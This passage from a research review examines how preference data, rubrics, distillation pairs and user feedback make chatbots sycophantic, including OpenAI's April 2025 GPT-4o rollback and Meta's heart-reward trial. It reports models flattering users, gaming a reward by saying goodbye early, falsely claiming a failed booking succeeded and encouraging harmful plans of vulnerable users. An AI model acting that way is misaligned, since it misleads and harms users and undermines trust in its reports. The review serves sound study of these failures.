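| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

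In HH-RLHF, raters strongly favoured agreement with valid claims and only slightly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, which is roughly what one would want. This suggests that much of the agreement Sharma's regression measured in the same dataset was agreement with valid claims.

Arena's votes are more worrying. The margin for invalid moral claims is the largest Bhattacharjee and colleagues list for Arena, and is higher than the margin for valid facts. Their general conclusion, that the preference for validation is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, does not hold here. However, a category needs only just over 100 pairs to be listed, and with so few pairs, chance could easily move the margin by 10 points. Arena's +23.4 would probably remain positive, but Community Alignment's −2.3 could easily be zero.

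These datasets differ in both who rated the answers and what the raters were asked to do. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the requests, while Community Alignment recruited people for a project about differing values. Only Arena's voters had asked the questions for themselves. Its high margin therefore fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but doesn't prove it.

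The stakes of a claim had no consistent effect either. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. So raters in general don't become more careful, or more eager for reassurance, when the stakes are higher.

These margins are also not adjusted for other differences between the answers, so if the more agreeable answer tends to be longer or better written, some of its wins are due to those qualities. The researchers analysed the votes without training any model on them, so they can't say how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

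### When the instructions reward support

In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did train models, with an LLM judge in place of human raters. They wanted to know whether a developer who asks a judge to reward a quality that seems good could end up rewarding agreement.

The researchers selected 20 values from a catalogue of about 3,600, choosing ones that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics openly encouraged it. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoid awkward corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. For each value, a paired rubric rewarded the opposite quality.

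The researchers used each rubric to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, then tested it on about 3,300 messages containing claims that called for challenge or qualification. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposing rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

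An average difference of 3 points is modest for two rubrics that ask for opposite things, and two-thirds of it came from the models trained to show the values. But it was still growing when training ended:

| Training step | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these values because they expected them to cause trouble. When they chose 20 others at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a badly worded rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice. Developers can read a rubric and remove an instruction to avoid corrections, which is much easier than finding out why thousands of people voted as they did.

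### Pairs that look neutral

The studies of preference data described so far all look for agreement in the answers themselves. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case where this method would have given the wrong prediction.

One study measured how easily a model abandons a correct answer. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then objects, for example by writing "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagrees. The study used 11 different objections and 1,000 questions that every model tested could answer. Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 31.6% after direct preference optimization (DPO).

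The DPO data contained almost nothing that resembled this behaviour. Of about 260,000 examples, only 4% had more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrected a fact in only 11. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, scored how strongly each answer endorsed the user's position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Preferred answers averaged 0.501 and rejected ones 0.511. When only one of the two answers endorsed the user's position, that answer was preferred 87.3% of the time if the position was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. By this measure, the model was trained to agree with users who were right and to correct those who were wrong.

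Blank and colleagues traced the problem to the models that had written the answers. In half of the data, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Call them C and R. If someone sees two answers, y and z, and knows that each model wrote one of them, the probability that C wrote y is

p_C(y)·p_R(z) / (p_C(y)·p_R(z) + p_C(z)·p_R(y))

where p_C(y) is the chance that C would write y. This equals σ(r(y) − r(z)), the Bradley-Terry formula, if the reward is

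r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

The reward that best explains the labels is therefore high for anything that C is more likely to write than R, whatever the subject. When faced with the 11 objections, the large Qwen model gave up its correct answer 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. The reward for giving up the answer is then about ln(22.5), or 3.1, and the reward for keeping it is slightly below zero. The training prompts don't contain such objections, but a model that learns to resemble C and differ from R may also do so in new situations.

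This also explains how the student can become more sycophantic than either teacher. DPO pushes it along the difference between the two, so it can pass C and keep going. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave up more than a third of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both cases. (The swap was no cure, since the model's accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to give a readable answer.)

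To test this more widely, the researchers trained 15 student models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But the more sycophantic teacher was often also the more capable one, so the students might have been learning something else that comes with capability.

Two pairs of teacher models help separate these explanations, but their results differ. OLMo 2 7B gives way more often than the larger OLMo 2 32B. After training, students gave way 17.9% of the time when the smaller model wrote the preferred answers and 11.9% when the larger one did, as the sycophancy explanation predicts. Qwen3 4B and 14B, however, give way about equally often, at 6.7% and 5.3%. Yet their students gave way 24.5% of the time when the 14B model wrote the preferred answers and only 6.6%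 when the 4B model did. The teachers' sycophancy can't account for a gap that large, so something else about the stronger model probably also matters.

The increase in sycophancy seems to depend on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. When Blank and colleagues used SFT to imitate only the preferred answers, the rate rose to 21%, an increase less than half as large as with DPO. Six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did. This is another reason to doubt Yang's comparison of the number of examples in each stage.

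Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference, and 75,000 pairs chosen at random from the Qwen data were enough to produce the full effect, so deleting a small group of bad examples would not have fixed the problem. A safer approach is to draw both preferred and rejected answers from many models. Tülu 3's original preference data did this, and DPO on that data reduced the model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models and trained it again, the rate rose to 27.0%.

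### Which findings conflict

Yang and colleagues found that DPO barely changed Olmo 3's tendency to abandon correct answers, while Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled it. Both groups tested the same published versions of the model. The wording of the objections probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues always proposed a specific wrong answer, while in their main test Blank and colleagues only told the model that it was wrong or asked if it was sure. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a wrong answer. Olmo 3 gave way to these 97.5% of the time before DPO, which left almost no room for an increase, and 96.7% afterwards. On this evidence, DPO made the model more likely to yield to mild pressure, but it already yielded to strong pressure before DPO.

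The two studies agree on Tülu 3, whose sycophancy score fell during DPO on Yang's factual test and on both versions of Blank's. Preference training can therefore reduce this kind of sycophancy as well as increase it, as Shapira and colleagues' theory allows. Blank's result doesn't contradict that theory, which concerns the reward for agreement on the prompt being answered. Blank and colleagues counted agreement on the training prompts, and a reward learned from one set of prompts can favour agreement on another.

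This limits what anyone can conclude from an audit of a preference dataset. A model trained on Community Alignment might still give way under pressure despite the dataset's small margin, and we can't tell from Arena's larger margin how much training on its votes would change a model. Arena's pairs also usually come from two different models. Although no one has tested this, the votes could teach a model to give way even when voters never reward it directly, if voters favour the stronger model and stronger models give way more easily.

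Sharma et al., Cheng et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. all found that preferred answers are, on average, somewhat more agreeable. Yang et al. found that models trained on other models' preferences were already sycophantic before that training. These results are compatible, and together they rule out only the strong claim that a chatbot becomes sycophantic because human raters teach it to be. The difference between Arena and Community Alignment on invalid moral claims is harder to explain, because existing data can't separate its possible causes.

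Sycophancy also has a cause outside training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 finished models, more than twice the average difference between their opposing rubrics.

The missing experiment would train copies of a single supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model on human votes, changing only who voted or how often the votes favoured unwarranted agreement. Researchers could then test each copy on facts and personal disputes, under both mild and strong pressure to agree.

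## What people choose when a chatbot agrees or disagrees

Votes in a preference dataset are only indirect evidence of whether people like agreement, because the more agreeable answer may also be longer or better written. Researchers can test this directly by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that approves of them or one that doesn't, then asking them about the chatbot and their own behaviour.

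### How often chatbots side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often ordinary chatbots approve of what users do. They gave 11 models three kinds of text: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

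The forum had judged all 2,000 posters in the wrong, but the models said they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases on average. When the models could write full answers instead of only a verdict, the figure was 56%. When the models took a clear side on the harmful statements, they approved 47% of the time, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

For the advice requests, the researchers compared the models' answers with popular Reddit replies and the answers of professional advice columnists. The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but journalists have interpreted it differently. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the figure as "49 percent more likely", while Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) gives it as "twice as likely".

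According to counts in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), among answers to advice requests that took a clear side, the models approved 87% of the time on average and people 39%. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, and it means the models approved more than twice as often as people did. The figure of 49 appears to be the average of this gap and the other two results, 51% and 47%, so it is in percentage points too. However, only the advice requests had a measured human rate. The researchers chose the forum posts so that the human rate would be zero, and the harmful statements came with no human answers.

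Most answers to the advice requests took no clear side, and these percentages leave them out. Across all answers, people openly approved in about 12% and openly disapproved in 19%, while the models approved in 25% and disapproved in 3%. Chatbots therefore differed from people at least as much in how rarely they disapproved of the user as in how often they approved.

Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, and companies have since released several newer generations, so the rates may no longer hold. The experiments that follow depend much less on which model is current.

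### Three experiments on personal conflicts

The researchers recruited 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two experiments, each participant imagined having written one of four forum posts. In one post, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, and the news reaches his sister-in-law, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The forum had found all four writers at fault, while GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either backed the writer or followed the forum's verdict.

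In the third experiment, people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the user's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions had instructions to stay polite and empathic.

Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales, except for questions about trust, which used scales from 0 to 7. The table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

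| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
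| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

"Making amends" combines three statements: that the participant should apologise, should do something to improve matters, and should change something about themselves. In the live chat, approval left people 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends, compared with 62% and 28% in the first experiment. People probably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, which would make those views harder for a chatbot to change.

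In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The messages were never sent, but this was the closest the project came to measuring behaviour.

### The same verdict in a colder voice

Chatbots that approve of what users do are usually warm too, so people might be responding to the warmth rather than the approval. Cheng and colleagues separated the two in the first experiment by having GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the intimate, casual tone of a close friend while keeping the content the same. Each participant saw either approval or disapproval, in either a warm voice or a neutral, machine-like one.

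Whether the chatbot sounded friendly or flat made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An experiment of this size could have missed an effect of a few tenths of a point, but that would be small compared with the effect of the chatbot's approval, which had raised people's sense of being right by about two points.

This supports treating warmth and sycophancy as different. Removing exclamation marks and expressions of concern from a chatbot's answers wouldn't protect users from undeserved approval. A developer could keep the warmth and still have the chatbot tell people when they are wrong.

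Tone did affect one judgement of the chatbot, which was how far people trusted its morals. Its approval raised that trust less when its tone was warm, perhaps because praise and friendliness together seem insincere. The result was only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people notice flattery and dislike it. Researchers at Northeastern University also found that people tend to get on better with chatbots that behave like them, so an outgoing manner won't please everyone.

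In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the replies were the same. Participants who were told a person wrote it rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted its author more, but the approving reply influenced both groups about equally.

TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* reports a similar test in which nearly 2,000 people read the same messages between a therapist and a client with depression. Participants who believed the therapist was a chatbot overwhelmingly found the messages judgmental, while those who believed it was a person did not. Together these results suggest that people can think poorly of a chatbot and still be swayed by it, which would make their ratings a bad measure of its influence.

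### Approval compared with what?

All three of Cheng's experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The researchers explain that they left one out because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. That is a good reason, but the lack of a neutral condition still limits the findings.

The disapproving chatbot was instructed to find the user in the wrong whatever had happened, even though the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a case. Its verdicts were therefore no more based on the facts than the approving chatbot's were. A candid adviser would side with some users but not others, and would often say that both people had a point. The live chat shows that people prefer blanket approval to blanket condemnation, but it doesn't show how they would rate candid advice.

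Secondly, the comparison can't show whether approval makes people more certain or disapproval makes them less certain. A University of Michigan experiment helps because it measured confidence before and after the chatbot's reply. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes how 482 adults each considered a dilemma with no right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. They made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and then read a reply that supported or challenged their reasoning.

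Support made people more confident, but being challenged did not significantly lower their confidence. If the same is true of Cheng's participants, the effect on them came mostly from the chatbot's approval. Participants the chatbot disagreed with also found it more machine-like and worse at understanding emotions, and they were less interested in using AI for such conversations again. So a developer who simply makes a chatbot disagree more often may lose users without changing their minds.

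*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The 438 participants each picked a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or an unmodified popular model.

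People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thoughts in more depth. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live chat, both models endorsed users about as often as the approving version of their chatbot had.

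Participants in Hall and Hart's experiment reported learning, but no test confirmed it. Their longer replies are better evidence because they are observed behaviour. But people who feel attacked also write at length, so the extra words may have been self-defence as much as reflection.

### What people enjoy and what changes their minds

A chatbot that agrees with users usually tells them that their view makes sense and also gives them facts and arguments that support it. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments that examined both, with a total of 3,285 participants. Participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot. The third experiment used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to separate the effect of validation from that of one-sided facts. People's enjoyment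 came from the validation, but the change in their attitudes was due to the one-sided facts.

In conversations about personal conflicts, Cheng's approving chatbot encouraged users to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the disapproving one did so far more often. The researchers suggest this may be one reason for the drop in users' willingness to make amends, though the analysis was exploratory.

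If the finding on politics also applies to personal disputes, a developer could build a chatbot that people like and that also informs them. When a user is hurt after an evening with a sister-in-law, for example, the chatbot could acknowledge the hurt and then describe how the evening probably looked to her. People might not like this as much as sympathy alone, because an unwelcome fact can spoil the sympathy that came before it.

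Users are unlikely to correct a chatbot's one-sidedness through low ratings. After the live chat, 7% of people who had used the approving chatbot described it in written comments as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disapproving one. Some praised the approving chatbot for "guidance free from bias". In the second experiment, approval had the most effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

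### A rating comes before the consequences

The quality ratings suggest roughly how these preferences would affect training. In the live chat, the approving chatbot scored 0.46 points higher than the disapproving one. The width of the confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference is about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the approving chatbot will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time.

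The 59% happens to equal the share of votes that the more agreeable answer won in Anthropic's dialogues and on Arena, when the two answers differed in agreeableness. Strong optimisation could turn this modest preference, like the one in those votes, into near-constant approval. The 59% is only an estimate, because each participant rated one chatbot and never compared two answers.

In Cheng's experiments, the researchers changed a chatbot's instructions and measured the effect on people, but they didn't train a model on the resulting ratings. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science*, therefore slightly overstates the findings when it says the experiments established a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave afterwards. The link from ratings to a more sycophantic model rests on other evidence.

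Another problem is that people often rate an answer just after reading it, when they can report how it felt but don't yet know whether the advice was good. If the advice was not to apologise, a friendship may cool over the months after the rating. The psychologist Anat Perry, in Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), describes the friction in human relationships as something people need but "don't always appreciate at the moment". Her example is a friend who says that it's time to get out of bed, or that you did something wrong and should apologise.

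Ratings given at the end of a conversation can also overstate its benefit. In the same discussion, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says that people feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring, but that the relief is temporary.

The evidence for later harm, however, is weaker than the evidence for immediate liking. Cheng and colleagues asked people straight after the conversation what they intended to do, but didn't follow up to find out who apologised or whether the apology helped. In an ambiguous conflict, it isn't clear that being more willing to apologise is better. A developer who wanted to train on later judgements would have to ask users days afterwards, when fewer would reply and much else would have happened. Their answers would also apply to the whole conversation, making it harder to tell which message had helped.

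Length raises the same problem in a milder form. Padding wastes readers' time immediately, so attentive readers can mark it down on the spot. It is harder to judge whether a long explanation is right. If it seems thorough, readers may trust it more and discover a mistake only when they act on it. A short answer can also cause trouble later if it leaves out a warning the reader didn't know to ask for. These experiments varied approval, so they can't show how large such effects are. To measure them, researchers would need to give people short and long versions of the same correct and incorrect answers, then compare people's confidence on first reading with their judgement once they knew the outcome.

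### Whether to give people what they choose

Someone could accept all these findings and still object to training a chatbot against its users' wishes. Adults choose their own friends and newspapers, and nobody requires those choices to improve them. A person who has been thinking about a quarrel for days may want sympathy, and may know that is what they are getting. A company that disregards this preference is replacing the person's view of how to live with its own.

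Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model is released, and their own measure could serve as one. But they acknowledge that their human baseline, drawn from Reddit and advice columns, probably reflects American norms. A chatbot trained to match that baseline would apply those norms to quarrels in families that don't share them.

The argument that people should get the chatbot they prefer is strongest when they know what they are choosing. Those who called the approving chatbot objective don't seem to have chosen sympathy over honesty, since they believed its opinion was honest. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" is usually asking for a judgment, and an automatic "no" doesn't give them one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be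 insincere. If informed users still preferred the approving chatbot, the case for letting them have it would be much stronger.

Training on everyone's ratings is also different from respecting each user's choice. If training amplifies the majority's preference for approval, the chatbot will also approve of people who would have preferred to hear the other side. A setting that let each user ask for sympathy or a frank opinion would serve both groups better, though most people never change settings and would still get the company's default.

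## User feedback as a training signal and the GPT-4o update

A company with a live product can collect ratings like those researchers gathered in the experiments from its own users, at almost no cost, and add them to the training reward. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

### What a click records

Paid raters judge every answer they are shown, usually against another answer to the same prompt, but users rarely rate answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people using the Meta AI chatbot left a heart-shaped "love" reaction on about 0.1% of its messages. These reactions were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often left one as they were saying goodbye.

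To turn the hearts into a reward, the researchers trained a model to predict P, the chance that an answer would receive one. For each answer it minimised

−[s · log P + (1 − s) · log(1 − P)]

where s is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. An excellent answer that nobody reacted to therefore gets the same label as a bad one.

The formula also contains only one answer, so the prompt's contribution to the score doesn't cancel as it does in Bradley-Terry training. A reward model can therefore predict feedback well just by classifying the type of conversation. If hearts are ten times as common in friendly chat as in coding, a model that can only distinguish chat from code will predict them much better than chance, even though it can't identify the better of two replies.

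*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the training of an engaging chatbot already in public use. It reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that reward models learned to detect the activity. These models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Han and colleagues tested how much the lack of pairs matters. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the raters had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than one trained on pairs. But every answer had a label from someone who had compared it with another, so the test doesn't show what happens when 999 messages in 1,000 get no reaction.

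Users' written replies can contain more information than a click, because a person may explain what was wrong. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on such replies. About 82% of follow-up messages gave no explicit verdict on the previous answer, and the rest were noisy, especially where safety was involved. The reward models still performed about as well as conventional ones or better, and improved as more users contributed.

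A company can also count return visits instead of opinions, assuming that people come back to a chatbot they like. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. If half of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds means about 52% do. People who give hearts on their first day may already be keener, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

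### The April 2025 update

OpenAI regularly updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT to change its personality and make it more helpful. The company tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and to how recent the training data was.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version.

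Users had complained of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a case in which someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

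### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. The short one states that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In its longer account, OpenAI is more careful about the cause. It states as a fact that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its "early assessment" is that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI believes they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift.

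OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that a matching user profile raises inappropriate agreement. Their finding makes it more plausible that memory contributed in April, but doesn't show that it did.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the old reward scores a correction 0.7 higher than an agreeing answer, and each of two changes reduces that margin by 0.4. The starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and β is 0.1. The ideal trained model would then agree at these rates:

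| Changes to the reward | Margin in favour of correcting | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.04% |
| Either one | 0.3 | 2% |
| Both | −0.1 | 54% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see little to worry about. In these accounts, OpenAI hasn't identified the primary signal or given any weights, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation with the real figures.

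Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation in *The New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which agrees with the short account. But several things changed at once, and neither account includes a test of each change alone, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

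### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the launch, including offline evaluations, which use prepared questions and generally looked good. These evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

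OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told the newspaper that people preferred the update's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Finally, experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The newspaper describes a more specific warning, reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing.

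OpenAI trusted its offline evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed because the tests were not independent of the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers likely to get a thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-ups among its measures in the A/B tests. If users overvalue flattery, both the reward and the tests favor the more flattering model. The offline evaluations didn't share this flaw, but they didn't measure sycophancy, which left the testers' impressions as the only check on it.

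OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let interested users try some models early, and describe known limitations in its release notes. It did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

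The company also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a sensible goal but hard to measure. Return visits are an obvious measure, but they don't show whether a person came back because yesterday's answer was useful or because it was flattering. By the newspaper's account, the April update also did better on daily returns.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because it restored a version from late March that Altman had also considered too sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports his complaint about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that he was including the March version. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

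### Raising the weight on hearts

The GPT-4o update doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback. Meta's experiment comes much closer, because the three models Han and colleagues compared differed only in the weight given to one reward.

All three models started from Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Training rewarded each model for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), using reward models based on experts' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a moderate version and 0.3 for an aggressive one. The researchers randomly assigned users of Meta AI to the three models, and each model answered at least a million prompts.

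| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in answer length | – | +1% | −2% |

The 28% increase is from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million messages. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can contribute many prompts and hearts.

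Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. The aggressive version's score dropped by 0.25, which corresponds to about 56% of raters preferring the baseline's answer. The moderate version's dropped by 0.07, which corresponds to only about 52%.

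The aggressive version also learned a way to earn hearts that did not improve its conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since people tended to react at the end of a conversation. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye early. When one user kept typing gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. The researchers did not see this repetition in the moderate version, but both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

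Lowering the weight kept the problem small but didn't remove its cause. When developers simply add the rewards together, a high heart score can make up for a low helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest preventing this in future training by counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high.

The heart-trained models wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks. Their largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers found their heart model poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and considered it useful only for tone and style.

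The researchers measured positive tone, not agreement with false beliefs, so these results don't show that the models became more sycophantic. One answer that their heart model scored highly encouraged a user to leave "the thug life" behind, so users may reward an answer that challenges them if it is encouraging enough. This is a single example, but it fits the earlier distinction between warmth and sycophancy.

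### When only a few users reward bad advice

Meta's results are averages over a large population. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when users differ in the behaviour they reward. The study used language models to simulate users, because testing harmful advice on real people would have been unethical and expensive.

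The chatbot was a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each round it talked to the simulated users, and the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from individual answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs of answers. The next round used the updated chatbot.

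They tried this in four settings, with simulated users who rewarded the wrong behaviour:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and rated the chatbot well later if they did it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
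- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except some about trying something harmful. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers also saw it in another model family, Gemma 2, in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

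Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style test with only a small share of users who reward bad advice, since it is unrealistic to assume that everyone does. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the description of their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints.

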